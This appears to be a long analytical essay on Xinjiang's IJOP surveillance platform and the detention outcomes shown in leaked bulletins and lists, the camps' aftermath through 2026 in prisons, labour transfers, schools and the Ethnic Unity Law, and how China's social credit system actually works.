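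The fourth document, *Bulletin No. 14* (2017), is the only one that shows how officials acted on a full week of flags. From 19 to 25 June, the IJOP sent the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" to officials in four southern prefectures. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. They put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance and listed 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". The four outcomes add up to 23,993 people, leaving 419 unaccounted for.

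Officials therefore sent 64 per cent of the flagged people to camps within the week, and 67 per cent to either a camp or criminal detention. If officials could not find any of the 5,508, they interned or arrested about 87 per cent of the people they did find. The 87 per cent figure is less certain, because officials may have found some of the 5,508 and left them alone. Some people on the list had moved away, and others were dead, with someone else still using their documents, but the bulletin also describes public employees and university students as "difficult to handle".

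The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials thought almost everyone the system had identified was worth detaining or interning. That is roughly true of only two of the four prefectures.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | Share interned or arrested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | none listed | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
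| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| All four, as stated | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 67% |

The shares in the table are percentages of all flagged people. In Kashgar, most of the remainder were people whom officials could not detain, and excluding them raises the share to 92 per cent. The prefecture counts of flagged people add up to 200 more than the stated total because of an error in either the bulletin or its English translation, but this changes none of the shares by more than about six percentage points. The prefecture breakdown for surveillance is too garbled to use.

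Hotan interned or arrested nearly three times as large a share of its flagged people as Kizilsu did. A gap that large suggests that local officials had a good deal of influence over what happened to people after they were flagged. But the people in Kizilsu may also have been flagged for less serious reasons, or more of them may have been away.

The bulletin called for decisions based on the type and number of "tags" attached to each person, with harsher measures for people who had several. It also made allowances for status. A public employee whose check turned up nothing could resolve the matter by writing a guarantee for the work unit, and a student would receive "criticism and education".

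The week is a poor basis for an annual estimate, even though multiplying its internments by 52 gives about 815,000 people from these four prefectures, which seems to confirm the familiar estimate of a million. On 19 June, the day the week began, Zhu inspected the platform in Kizilsu and called for the region to send more data to the prefectures, so the 24,412 names may have included a backlog. June 2017 also fell in the busiest season for internment. In records from Karakax, a county in Hotan, 44 per cent of the dated internments took place in April, May and June of that year. All four prefectures are in the south, where the crackdown was most severe, and Zhu was pressing their officials for results.

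### The reasons on the Aksu and Karakax lists

The bulletins give totals, while two leaked lists give the reasons officials recorded for individuals. Researchers matched some of the entries in these lists to real people. The Aksu List, from late 2018, names more than 2,000 Uyghurs from one part of Aksu prefecture whom officials sent to camps after the IJOP flagged them. It gives a sentence or two of explanation for most of them.

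Many of the reasons for detention concern religion, such as studying the Quran without permission or wearing a veil. One man was detained for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. Other reasons have no obvious connection with religion. Officials detained people for using Zapya or a VPN, travelling to another part of Xinjiang without telling the authorities, repeatedly switching off a phone, or having been born after 1980. They detained one man for failing to pay rent on his land, a woman for going once to Kashgar and spending one night in Hotan in 2013, and another person for losing an identity card that someone else then used.

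Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for detaining about 10 per cent of the people on the list, but accused none of them of committing, plotting or inciting violence. Roughly one in five of this group had downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were relatives of someone who had done so, or of someone detained for terrorism or extremism. So only about 2 per cent of the people on the whole list had themselves done something that officials classed as terrorist or extremist.

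The Karakax List is a 137-page table from 2019 about 311 people whom the authorities had sent to camps and who had relatives abroad. Each entry covers the person's family, neighbours and religious upbringing, and ends with a verdict on whether to release them. Zenz (2020), in *The Karakax List*, grouped the reasons for interning these people and 173 others in the table into eight overlapping categories. The most common was breaking birth-control rules, followed by being "untrustworthy", religion, and links abroad. An IJOP notification came sixth.

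That ranking counts against the idea that an algorithm chose the detainees. The Aksu List can't be used to measure how much the IJOP mattered, since it includes only people whom the platform had flagged. In Karakax, officials usually recorded a reason other than the IJOP, but they may have left the IJOP out even when it had supplied the name. The Karakax list also isn't a representative sample of detainees, because every one of its 311 main cases had a relative abroad. Still, the village teams could clearly fill camps by themselves. In Hotan prefecture, the authorities made each team member, official or village policeman responsible for 40 households. The teams visited homes during the day and met in the evening to discuss whom to suspect. One team in Uqturpan county reported in June 2017 that its evaluation meetings had sent 54 "untrustworthy" people away to study.

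Officials often used "untrustworthy" as little more than a label for an age group. They applied it to 116 of the 484 interned people on the Karakax List, and in 98 of these cases they gave only the decade of the person's birth. The forms the teams used had columns for people born in the 1980s, 1990s and 2000s. Officials would not need a data platform to find out who in a village is under 40.

Quotas also appear to have affected who was detained. An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that the authorities at first detained people for spreading terrorist videos, funding a banned group or taking part in riots. Later, the official said, each locality had a quota, and the authorities began to detain people at random, including drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people who were lazy, and accused them all of extremism. This is one person's account,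 but a quota would help to explain why so many of the recorded reasons for detention are so weak.

The same official described how the checks had become lax by 2019. If the system had lost track of a villager, officials would go to his house and ask whether he had been working in the fields. Once he said yes, they filled in the form and left. Earlier, when someone was marked as suspicious, the police and the village committee had usually taken the person away. The number of detentions could therefore rise or fall with how officials responded to flags, even if the software kept producing them at the same rate.

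### Who decided on release

In November 2017, the Autonomous Region Party Political and Legal Affairs Commission set out the formal release procedure in a secret order on running the camps, *Opinions on further strengthening and standardizing vocational skills education and training centers*. Detainees had to complete their minimum year, reach the least strict section of the camp and earn enough points for study, discipline and "ideological transformation". An evaluation team under the camp's Party secretary then wrote an assessment and checked the person against the IJOP. If no new problem appeared, the case went to the county for another review and then to the prefecture for the final decision. The IJOP check could therefore block a release, but passing it was not enough to secure one. Even those who passed every stage had to spend another three to six months in skills classes.

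Local authorities in each detainee's home area wrote the verdicts on the Karakax List, and other officials sometimes overruled them. In 74 per cent of the 311 main cases, the last recorded verdict was release. Another 13 per cent were to be released after finishing the compulsory year, and 12.5 per cent were to stay in the camp or face harsher detention. Release did not necessarily restore a person's freedom, because it often led to close supervision or a job in an industrial park.

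Officials judged detainees partly by their families, and in about 60 per cent of cases they mentioned relatives' behaviour in the verdict. One person had to stay partly because the family had missed flag-raising ceremonies. Another had to stay because officials feared that he would take revenge for his brother, who had left re-education paralysed. Officials could also change their verdicts repeatedly. For one detainee, they recommended release, reversed the decision, confirmed the reversal, recommended release again and then reversed it again.

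Religion had the strongest measurable effect on whether detainees were released. A quarter of those interned for a religious reason had to remain, compared with 3 per cent of those whose only recorded fault was being "untrustworthy". In a statistical model that also allowed for age and links abroad, a religious reason cut the odds of release by about two-thirds. The model did not explain most of the differences between cases, which Zenz attributes mainly to officials' judgements of detainees and their relatives. The low figure for the "untrustworthy" suggests that officials often had nothing else against them. In one such verdict, officials wrote that the person had no extreme religious thinking.

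### A hypothetical on base rates

The Chinese authorities say their predictive systems target criminals "with precision". Nobody outside the government has the figures to test this claim for the IJOP, but an invented example can show how hard such precision would be to achieve. The difficulty comes from the base rate, the share of a population that actually has the characteristic the police are looking for.

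Suppose a region has 10 million people and 1 in 10,000 of them is planning violence. That makes 1,000 planners and 9,999,000 other people. Suppose also that a system detects 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else, which would be very good for a prediction about human behaviour.

- Correct flags: 90 per cent of 1,000 = 900.
- False alarms: 1 per cent of 9,999,000 = 99,990.
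- Share of flags that are correct: 900 ÷ 100,890 = 0.9 per cent.

Fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. Even if the system detected every planner, still just under 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the system would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 innocent people to about 1 in 11,000.

Even if few flags were correct, they would do limited harm if officials treated each one as a reason to investigate further. If their checks cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged and none of the planners, nearly half of those still under suspicion would be planners. But in the week of Bulletin No. 14, officials interned or arrested 67 per cent of the people flagged. At that rate, the hypothetical region would detain about 67,000 innocent people to catch roughly 600 planners.

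Phone searches give some idea of what police rules picked up. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) compared files on Urumqi residents' phones with a police master list. It found more than 1,000 different matching files on about 1,400 phones. Of these files, 57 per cent appeared to be common Islamic material, including readings from every chapter of the Quran. A rule that treats a Quran recording as suspicious will flag many people in a Muslim region, but the 57 per cent isn't a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows which of the phones' owners, if any, planned violence.

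### Whether accuracy was the aim

The calculation above assumes that the authorities were looking for people who planned violence. Some evidence suggests that they were, at least at first. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that the early arrests concerned terrorist videos, funding and riots, and the Zapya search excluded 98 per cent of the users it covered.

Most of the evidence suggests that the camps targeted a wider group than suspected terrorists. Human Rights Watch concluded from the app that gathering information to counter genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the system. A detention quota does not depend on how many people are dangerous, and a person's decade of birth is almost no evidence of plans for an attack. The camps were for people who might be disloyal or might become more religious, and officials defined both categories so broadly that they covered a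 large part of the population.

If the target is that broad, most of the system's flags are correct by the authorities' own standard. If 1 person in 10 fits their description of someone who needs re-education, and the other rates in the example stay the same, the system produces 900,000 correct flags and 90,000 false alarms, so 91 per cent of its flags are correct. A man who taught his children the Quran without permission would count as a correct flag, because he was the kind of person the rules were meant to identify.

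Officials also had reason to accept many wrongful detentions. In the first example there are 111 false alarms for every correct flag. An official who cares only about his own position will detain everyone on the list if missing one attacker would hurt him more than 111 times as much as detaining one innocent person. In Xinjiang that condition was easy to meet. Missing an attacker could end an official's career, and those who failed to carry out the campaign risked detention themselves, especially if they came from a minority. Wrongly interning a farmer carried almost no risk for an official, because the farmer had no lawyer and no court to go to.

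Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness was deliberate, because people who don't know what is forbidden live in fear. Former residents describe being so afraid that they gave up any serious conversation with their families. But quotas and careless checks would produce random detentions even if nobody had planned them, so the randomness is weak evidence of intent.

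The IJOP was harmful even though its rules were crude. A village official could easily list the young men in the village, but had no way of knowing who had closed three phone accounts or taken a call from Turkey. The IJOP could find such people across the whole region because it linked records through a single identity number, which requires a large database but very little intelligence. The harm came from combining these searches with officials who had orders to detain anyone they could not clear. Officials sent 15,683 people to the camps from one week's list of names, produced by software that may have been no more sophisticated than a spreadsheet.

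## Checking what followed the camps

Whether a government relaxes once its control is secure matters a great deal for the forecast, and the years since 2019 are the nearest available test. The party-state reports no terrorist attack in Xinjiang since 2016, officials have closed the camps, and in September 2025 Xi Jinping went to the region for its seventieth anniversary. No top leader had attended such an anniversary before, according to the Xinjiang scholar Timothy Grose in *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*. If security leads to relaxation, there should be signs of it by now. Alternatively, the party-state may have replaced an expensive emergency campaign with cheaper controls that it can keep up permanently.

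### From camps to prisons

The re-education camps closed, most of them by the end of 2019. The Xinjiang Victims Database has documented what happened to more than 1,000 people who left them. But Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that nobody had published a count of the closed sites, so the evidence is good for the system as a whole but patchy for individual camps.

While the camps emptied, the authorities went on building prisons. Amnesty International's *The debate around the evolution of the internment camp system* cites satellite research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that the authorities had built or enlarged at least 61 detention facilities between July 2019 and July 2020. At least 14 of them, mostly prisons, were still under construction. Robinson and Mann (2021), in *Explaining Variation in the Growth and Decline of Detention Facilities Across Xinjiang*, measured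 how brightly the sites were lit at night and also concluded that long-term prisons had become a higher priority than re-education centres. A Financial Times analysis of May 2026, cited by Human Rights Watch (2026), found that Xinjiang appears to have more prison space per person than anywhere else in the world. Prison space is evidence of what the authorities have built, and some of it may be empty.

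Detention without a sentence also continued. Radio Free Asia's *China has half a million Uyghurs in prison or detention* (2025) reports on a review of the years 2022 to 2024 by the historian Rian Thum for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. Thum found that officials were making more use of *kanshousuo*, jails that are nominally for people awaiting trial. *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended* (Zenz, 2026) describes an order of early 2023 that gave local authorities in the Uyghur heartland strict quotas for short-term detention. To meet them, officials searched ten years of residents' records for past disobedience. Officials had used the same method in 2017, but for much longer detentions.

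### How many people are still in prison

The number of people prosecutors charged fell from 215,823 in 2017 to 44,603 in 2021. The Financial Times' *How China is breaking apart a people and its culture* (2026) gives a total of just over 578,000 for 2017 to 2022, which implies about 37,000 in 2022. Thum thinks the rate of new imprisonment has fallen almost to that of other provinces, though he considers the government data somewhat unreliable.

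The prison sentences are long, however. The Uyghur Human Rights Project found that sentences averaged 8.5 years across 19,014 well-documented cases, excluding life sentences. A typical prisoner jailed in 2017 would therefore be due for release around the end of 2025 or in 2026.

The Victims Database has estimated how many people remain in prison. In each of three southern townships with detailed records, 4.8 per cent of residents were serving prison terms. The database rounded this up to 5 per cent and applied it to the 9.2 million Uyghurs of the four southern prefectures, which gave 460,000 prisoners. It then assumed that all of them were detained in 2017, and used the sentence lengths in its own records to subtract those whose terms would have ended by the start of 2027. That left about 120,000 southern Uyghurs still in prison, which the database calls a conservative estimate.

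The 120,000 figure fits the end of 2027, because the calculation subtracts everyone due for release during that year. The same calculation gives about 171,000 for the end of 2026. The starting number also looks too high, because prosecutors charged only 351,369 people of all ethnic groups in the region in 2017 and 2018 together.

The official prosecution figures are a safer starting point. The table below combines them with the database's sentence lengths, assuming that the authorities release people when their sentences end.

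| Year of prosecution | People prosecuted | Share still in prison at the end of 2026 | People still in prison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 215,823 | 37% | 80,000 |
| 2018 | 135,546 | 40% | 54,000 |
| 2019 | 96,596 | 43% | 41,000 |
| 2020 | 48,258 | 66% | 32,000 |
| 2021 | 44,603 | 82% | 37,000 |
| 2022 | about 37,000 | 97% | 36,000 |
| Total | about 578,000 | 48% | 280,000 |

The total of 280,000 is probably too high for these six years, since the later prosecutions will include more ordinary crimes with short sentences. But it excludes everyone sentenced before 2017 or after 2022. The same method gives about 390,000 for the end of 2024. Thum's estimate from early 2025 is higher, at more than half a million in prison or extrajudicial detention, partly because it covers more kinds of custody.

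In April 2024 the Uyghur Human Rights Project argued that new prisoners were probably replacing those who left, keeping the prison population about the same. That was plausible then, because most of the sentences from 2017 had not ended. It is harder to believe now, because by this method the number in prison was about 530,000 at the end of 2021, and keeping it there would have taken more than 60,000 new long-term prisoners a year since 2022. Nobody can rule out that prosecutors charged that many, because their total for 2023 is missing.

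### Releases, passports and phone calls

How the party-state treats prisoners when their sentences end is better evidence of its intentions than the number of people in prison. The Victims Database has found indirect evidence of some releases. In March 2025 an economic zone in Kashgar published a list of 20 people who had finished a course in courier work, and eight of them were known prisoners from Konasheher whose terms had ended. A man from Aksu was due for release in March 2022, and in 2025 he put a notice in the local paper about scrapping a motorbike he had registered four months after that date.

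Other prisoners had their sentences extended. Ismayil Sidiq, a farmer, was serving ten years when a court added 11 more because he had prayed in secret, scolded other prisoners for informing on him and refused to write a "thought report". That verdict came in 2018, at the height of the campaign, while most of the evidence of on-time releases is recent. The database contains more reports of on-time releases than of extended sentences but, according to the database, there are too few of either to support a firm conclusion. It also lists 177 people who died while serving their sentences.

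There is no news of most prisoners. Yalkun Uluyol, who researches China for Human Rights Watch, has heard nothing from his father since 2018, according to SBS News' *Satellite imagery reveals 'one of the largest detention campaigns since WWII'* (2026). Some families abroad learn of a release but keep quiet because they fear publicity would harm the person released.

Travel restrictions have eased slightly. Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities still severely restrict Uyghurs who want to go abroad, but let selected Uyghurs from the diaspora make controlled visits. Some visitors said officials had pressed them for information about activists. Nobody outside the government knows how many Uyghurs hold a passport they can use. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Fading Ties* describes people abroad who are afraid to phone relatives because the authorities might punish the family.

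### State labour transfers

Labour transfers are government programmes that move rural people into paid work away from home, within Xinjiang or in other provinces. They were already running when the camps were full and have continued since. Officials describe them as voluntary poverty relief.

Thum's report puts close to 3 million people in forced labour in 2023, but that figure probably counts placements rather than people. According to Grose, the official figure of just over three million for the first nine months of that year uses a Chinese unit that counts workers again each time they are placed. The government also reported 3.17 million transfers in 2021, although two years earlier it had put the region's entire surplus rural workforce at 2.59 million.

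Some placements may exist only on paper. Grose quotes the published diary of Shao Xiangli, an official posted to a village near Atush. In March 2018 Shao wrote that seven or eight villagers had come to him in one day with reasons for not going. Two months later he and the village secretary reviewed 454 people and could class very few as transferred, which left them far short of their quota. They discussed whether some should be "designated" as transferred anyway.

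The diary is excellent evidence that villagers were unwilling and officials were under pressure, but it dates from a time when refusing could look like disloyalty, which could lead to a camp. The evidence of coercion today is thinner. The main new witness is Zhang Yabo, a Han police officer who served in Xinjiang from 2014 to 2023. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China’s Police Apparatus* (2026) cites his account as proof that forced labour has become more pervasive and harder to detect. He was in a position to know, but he is one man, and the foundation campaigns against the Chinese government. Large-scale labour transfers are certainly in use, but nobody can say what share of the workers would have refused if they had felt free to.

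The transfers also disperse Uyghurs. In 2020 one village near Kashgar kept one worker at home from each household with two or more, and assigned the other by age. Those under 30 went outside Xinjiang, those between 30 and 45 went elsewhere in the region, and older workers went to jobs nearby. A report from Nankai University in Tianjin recommended such transfers to "reduce the population density of Uyghurs in Xinjiang". Other programmes bring workers in from the rest of China, but the groups that Grose found are small. One county in Yunnan sent 1,653 people in three cohorts between 2023 and 2025.

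### Boarding schools, language and religion

The clearest growth since the camps closed has been in boarding schools. In Guma, a county in Hotan prefecture, 27,569 children were boarding in 2024, including 12,070 at primary school. In nearby Niya, Grose's figures imply that about 28 per cent of primary pupils and just over 60 per cent of those aged 12 to 15 were boarders. Thum found that officials aimed to enrol every child of middle-school age. The schools are in use, but that target is still a plan.

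Attendance at boarding schools is voluntary on paper, but in many rural areas the authorities have merged village schools into them, leaving families with few alternatives. Rural mergers have produced boarding schools in other parts of China too, and dormitories alone do not prove an intention to separate children from their culture. Xinjiang differs in the language of teaching. Children in Kashgar told Han visitors that lessons were entirely in Chinese. One boy said that it was all right to speak Uyghur at home, but boarders don't go home in the afternoon. A few schools may still teach Uyghur, since a video from January 2026 named two.

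Human Rights Watch cites a Victims Database estimate that more than 140,000 children in southern Xinjiang were separated from their parents in 2017 and 2018, largely because of detention. It is unclear what has happened to them since.

The limits on religion have also stayed. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said in August 2024 that "many problematic laws and policies remain in place". The rules are therefore known, but how strictly local officials now enforce them is difficult to check from abroad, because there is no record of people who have learned to pray in secret or of officials who ignore violations.

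### Fewer checkpoints, more tourists

Thum found fewer police checkpoints and less visible surveillance. He added that his findings did not cover surveillance people cannot see, and that newer methods may have replaced some of the older equipment. Visitors can confirm that a checkpoint has gone, but not whether the police still run the IJOP behind it or how officials now respond to its flags.

Purchases provide a little evidence about less visible surveillance. For *Hardwired Repression*, a study for the American research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched about 420,000 government-approved projects. One was an October 2024 contract for a vocational school in Yanqi county. For 796,900 yuan, the school was to receive 15 face-recognition devices on its canteen and buildings, and software that sends an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. Kondi writes as if the system were already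 tracking students' every move, but the contract is evidence only that it was purchased. Schools elsewhere in China buy similar equipment.

Tourists have returned. The regional government counted about 300 million visits in 2024, nearly all by people from other parts of China. Tourism is central to Beijing's account of these years, in which Xinjiang has moved from terrorism to stability and then to prosperity. The government also cites 7 per cent economic growth in 2021, jobs for poor villagers and subsidised schools.

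Much of this is true. Fluent Mandarin does help young Uyghurs find work. The original scheme for sending Xinjiang teenagers to high schools in eastern China was voluntary and often cheaper than a local school, so some families were glad of the places. But growth and tourism are compatible with coercion, and the way police treat Han tourists in Kashgar doesn't show how they treat Uyghurs.

### The Ethnic Unity Law

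The Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress turned much of what officials were already doing in Xinjiang into national law. China's legislature passed it on 12 March 2026 by 2,756 votes to three, with three abstentions, according to JURIST's *China passes ‘ethnic unity’ law critics say threatens minority rights*. It came into force on 1 July.

Its 65 articles require state bodies, schools, companies and social organisations to promote a shared Chinese national identity. Four of the duties and powers matter most here:

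- Schools must use Mandarin as the basic language of teaching. The law on regional autonomy of 1984 had told schools with mostly minority pupils to teach in their languages where possible.
- Parents must bring up their children to be loyal to the Party and the country, and must not teach them ideas that harm ethnic unity.
- Local governments must watch for ethnic tensions and give early warning of them, a form of preventive repression that AI could make much easier.
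- People and organisations outside China can be liable for undermining ethnic unity.

China cannot arrest a Uyghur in Munich under this law, but it can question his parents or detain him if he visits. Amnesty International warned that officials could apply the law to peaceful advocacy for minority rights by anyone, anywhere.

Eight UN rapporteurs, independent experts who monitor particular rights for the Human Rights Council, sent Beijing their objections to the law on 16 April 2026, according to ISHR's *UN experts warn new ‘ethnic unity’ law in China* (2026). They saw risks to freedom of expression and religion, and to children's right to use their own language. Tibet Watch's *China’s legal warfare against Tibet and the threat beyond its borders* (2026) adds that they were concerned for parents and teachers and thought the law contradicted existing Chinese legislation. Their most important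 point for a forecast, quoted by the International Campaign for Tibet, was their fear that the law could turn "temporary or experimental regional measures into binding nationwide obligations".

Beijing presents the law differently. *China adopts law to promote ethnic unity and development* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes it as a legal foundation for "national cohesion and common prosperity" among China's 56 ethnic groups. Both sides say that the law's purpose is a single national identity, but they disagree about whether minorities may decline it.

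Five months is too short a time to judge the law's effects, but the law is evidence of the government's plans. A government that was easing its control over minorities would have had little reason to pass it.

### Relaxation or cheaper control

People on both sides of this argument tend to cite the reduced police presence. We would expect fewer checkpoints if the party-state had relaxed, but also if the people most likely to resist were in prison, their neighbours had learned to be careful, and cameras were enough to monitor everyone else. Since fewer checkpoints are equally likely under both explanations, they can't favour either. The fall in prosecutions has the same defect, because a campaign that has already imprisoned its targets will have fewer people left to charge.

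Other observations would separate the two:

| What to look for | Relaxation | Permanent control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners from 2017 and 2018 | Pardons or early release, then ordinary life | Full terms, then supervision or assigned work | No mass pardons; some releases on time |
| Passports and calls abroad | Available to anyone | Only for selected people, with conditions | Selected people only |
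| Refusing a job transfer or a boarding school | No penalty | Pressure on the family | Strong evidence of pressure in 2018, less since |
| Response to a new attack or protest | Police pursue those involved | Officials detain whole categories of people | No large test since 2019 |

Permanent control is the better reading of this evidence. The party-state has reduced new imprisonment and daily harassment, which makes a real difference to people's lives, but it has extended its efforts to change how Uyghurs work, speak and bring up their children. There is less support for calling this control cheaper. Boarding schools, prisons and subsidised jobs all cost money, and none of these sources compares their total cost with what the authorities spent in 2017.

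Foreign pressure might also explain why the camps closed. ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* (2026) concludes that the international response has largely dissipated. If foreign criticism had been the only thing keeping the camps shut, officials could now reopen them. There is no sign that they have, perhaps because they no longer need the camps.

One weakness of the test is that the party-state may not feel secure. Human Rights Watch notes that senior leaders who visit Xinjiang still describe measures to "safeguard social stability" as priorities. Someone who expects a secure government to relax can reply that this one doesn't feel secure yet, even ten years after the crackdown began and with hardly any open resistance left. That reply is hard to refute, but it makes the theory less useful because it leaves unclear how much control would be enough.

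The next good evidence should come in 2027, when the ten-year sentences imposed in 2017 end. About 51,000 Uyghurs in southern Xinjiang are due for release that year, according to the Victims Database.

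## Separating the social credit system from the myth

The social credit system is the part of Chinese surveillance most foreigners have heard of, but none of the evidence from Xinjiang so far has involved it. In the popular account, cameras and internet monitoring feed an AI that gives every citizen a single score, which decides whether they can borrow money, board a train or get a child into a good school. Vincent Brussee, an analyst at the Berlin think tank MERICS, collected versions of this story from European parliamentary debates and online commentary in *China's social credit score* (2022). One version, "If your score drops to 950, you will be subject to re-education," mixes up local points schemes with the Xinjiang camps.

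China's social credit system is a collection of blacklists, company files and local points schemes, run by different bodies that share little data. It does not give each citizen a single national score. Foreign accounts often wrongly include a private company's customer rating in the system. The IJOP, the police data platform used in Xinjiang, is separate from all of these.

### A plan against fraud and bad debts

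The system grew out of problems in China's markets in the 1990s and early 2000s, when counterfeit goods were widespread and companies did not pay their debts to one another. Planners first called it the "national credit system". They replaced "national" with "social" in 2002 to show that society, rather than the government, would build it, according to The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* English-language readers took "social" to mean personal behaviour.

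The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the main plan for the social credit system in June 2014. DigiChina's translation, *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), lists tax evasion, unsafe food, fake products and academic misconduct among the problems to solve, and sets goals for honesty in government, commerce, society and the courts. One goal for 2020 was "a credit investigation system covering the entire society". Credit investigation here means keeping records of who pays debts and obeys rules, not giving everyone a score.

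MERICS's *China’s Social Credit System in 2021* found that an all-encompassing score was never part of the original plan. Brussee writes that the State Council did not say until late 2016 that it would explore "a personal integrity score management system". By then some towns had been scoring their residents for years.

Neither the plan nor any other official document defined social credit. MERICS counted 47 institutions that helped shape the system, some with conflicting aims. When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what the system was, one admitted being unable to work it out and asked whether the researchers could explain it.

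### The courts' list of people who defy judgments

Most people punished by the social credit system are on a list kept by the Supreme People's Court. It names people and companies that have not obeyed a court order, usually an order to pay a debt. A creditor wins a lawsuit, the debtor does not pay, and the creditor asks the court to enforce the judgment. If the court then puts the debtor on the list, airlines and high-speed railways refuse to sell that person a ticket. The travel bans in many foreign reports come mainly from this list. They follow from a particular court order and do not depend on a score.

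The China Story puts the number of people on the courts' list at about nine million, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the population. It counts at least ten million people across all blacklists, so the courts' list accounts for up to 90 per cent of them. Brussee's earlier article, *China’s social credit system is actually quite boring* (2021), gives a lower share of about 75 per cent, but that figure covers companies as well as people.

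Courts value the list because many people ignore their judgments. The Supreme People's Court (2026) reported that Chinese courts took on 6.18 million enforcement cases in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than a year earlier, and that creditors recovered only about half of the money due to them. The court has attributed the recovery of 17 billion yuan from defaulters to the social credit system, though it has an obvious interest in reporting a large figure.

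The punishments can be far out of proportion to the offense. Courts have blacklisted companies over an unpaid fine of 500 yuan, about 70 dollars, and barred their executives from flying or leaving the country. In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, a late 2018 commentary for the Brookings Institution, Jamie Horsley described a student who wrongly lost a university place because his father had not repaid a bank loan. Another man had been removed from a blacklist, but nobody told his bank, and he learned of the mistake only when it refused him a credit card.

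### Ministry blacklists and company files

Ministries and local regulators keep blacklists for serious offences such as selling bad medicine, dumping pollutants or failing to pay wages. The lists were meant to stop offenders from moving to another province and starting again. When one agency lists a company, others are supposed to refuse it subsidies, licences or government contracts, under the slogan that whoever breaks the rules in one place should face restrictions everywhere. The agency can also list the company's legal representative and the people directly responsible.

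In practice, agencies often did not know whom other agencies had blacklisted. MERICS found that only 10 to 25 per cent of the records on various ministry blacklists reached the central social credit databases. One foreign company was listed with a serious offence on one official platform but had a clean record on another.

The tax blacklist gives an idea of who is on these lists today. Liu Kaixiong (2026) reported for Xinhua in *1,219 serious tax offenders have repaired their credit this year* that the tax authorities removed 12,028 names in the first nine months of 2026. The 1,219 in the headline were removed early because they paid what they owed, which was 1.355 billion yuan in total, or an average of 1.1 million yuan each. At that average, these are mostly businesses or rich people, and a farmer or an office worker is unlikely to be among them.

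Regulators are still adding blacklists, now with more procedure. China's financial regulator began one on 1 October 2026 for offences such as obtaining loans by fraud. According to *Rules issued for a blacklist of serious financial offenders* (Ni Runzhuo, 2026), officials must notify people before listing them and let them reply. People on the list can apply for removal after a year if they meet certain conditions. General rules on such "credit repair" had taken effect in April, according to *Corporate Reputation in China* by the law firm CMS.

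Companies do have something like the mythical score. Each has a file containing its registration details, permits, penalties and any blacklistings. In March 2026 the State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026) called for government bodies to grade companies from A to D at least once a year. A company's grade affects how often inspectors visit and whether officials give it subsidies or quicker service. Such ratings are a crude measure. Brussee noted that Alibaba, the e-commerce giant, held the highest possible credit score in its home province while the central government was pursuing it for monopolistic behaviour.

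### Sesame Credit

Ant Financial, an Alibaba subsidiary, launched Sesame Credit in 2015. Many Chinese consumers had no credit card and so no borrowing history, and the company tried to judge them by their shopping. Customers who opted in received a three-digit score. One executive suggested that people who bought beer might seem less trustworthy than people who bought nappies. The scores of a customer's friends made up 5 per cent of the customer's own score.

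Sesame Credit was the closest thing in China to the social credit score people imagine, a single number based on big data, consumer habits and social networks. But the government did not run it. The central bank had invited eight companies to prepare for credit-reporting licences, and in 2017 it refused one to Sesame Credit, which was rating borrowers while its owners lent to them, handled their payments and ran the shop where they bought goods. Sesame Credit still exists as a voluntary programme but is little used. The central bank keeps its own records of loans and repayments, much as credit bureaus do elsewhere.

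### How a "model" town scored its residents

The local points schemes are the part of the system closest to the myth, but they were never common. Only 19 of China's 330 or so cities have one, according to SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford University brief on research by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas. Their 2024 paper examines a north-eastern city of a million people, to which they give the pseudonym "Meritown". The authorities regard the city as a national model, and its scheme covers a wider range of behaviour than any other in China. Liu and Rona-Tas analysed its 2019 rules and 45 other policy documents, interviewed more than 100 residents and officials, and spent time in three neighbourhoods between 2019 and 2022.

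Every adult in Meritown started with 1,000 points and an A. Good or bad conduct moved the total up or down under 389 rules, 124 for rewards and 265 for penalties, and the total placed each person in one of eight classes from AAA to D. The traffic police and banks supplied some of the data. Members of village and neighbourhood committees reported the rest, including how people disposed of their rubbish. These are some of the rules:

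| Conduct | Effect |
|---|---:|
| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteer work | +50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Tutoring privately while teaching at a state school | −20 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Conviction for drunk driving | AAA falls straight to B |

The scoring system treats very different acts as equivalent. A man who hits his wife can restore his score with 300 hours of volunteering, whereas a court would have to consider what he did, why, and what happened to her.

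People in the top class got benefits such as discounted heating. Police monitored those who fell to class D, a serious consequence that supporters of the popular account could fairly cite. Seventy-one severe offences lowered a person's class immediately, and about a quarter of these were political, the largest share of any type. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning, which is legal in China but embarrasses local officials when their superiors hear of it.

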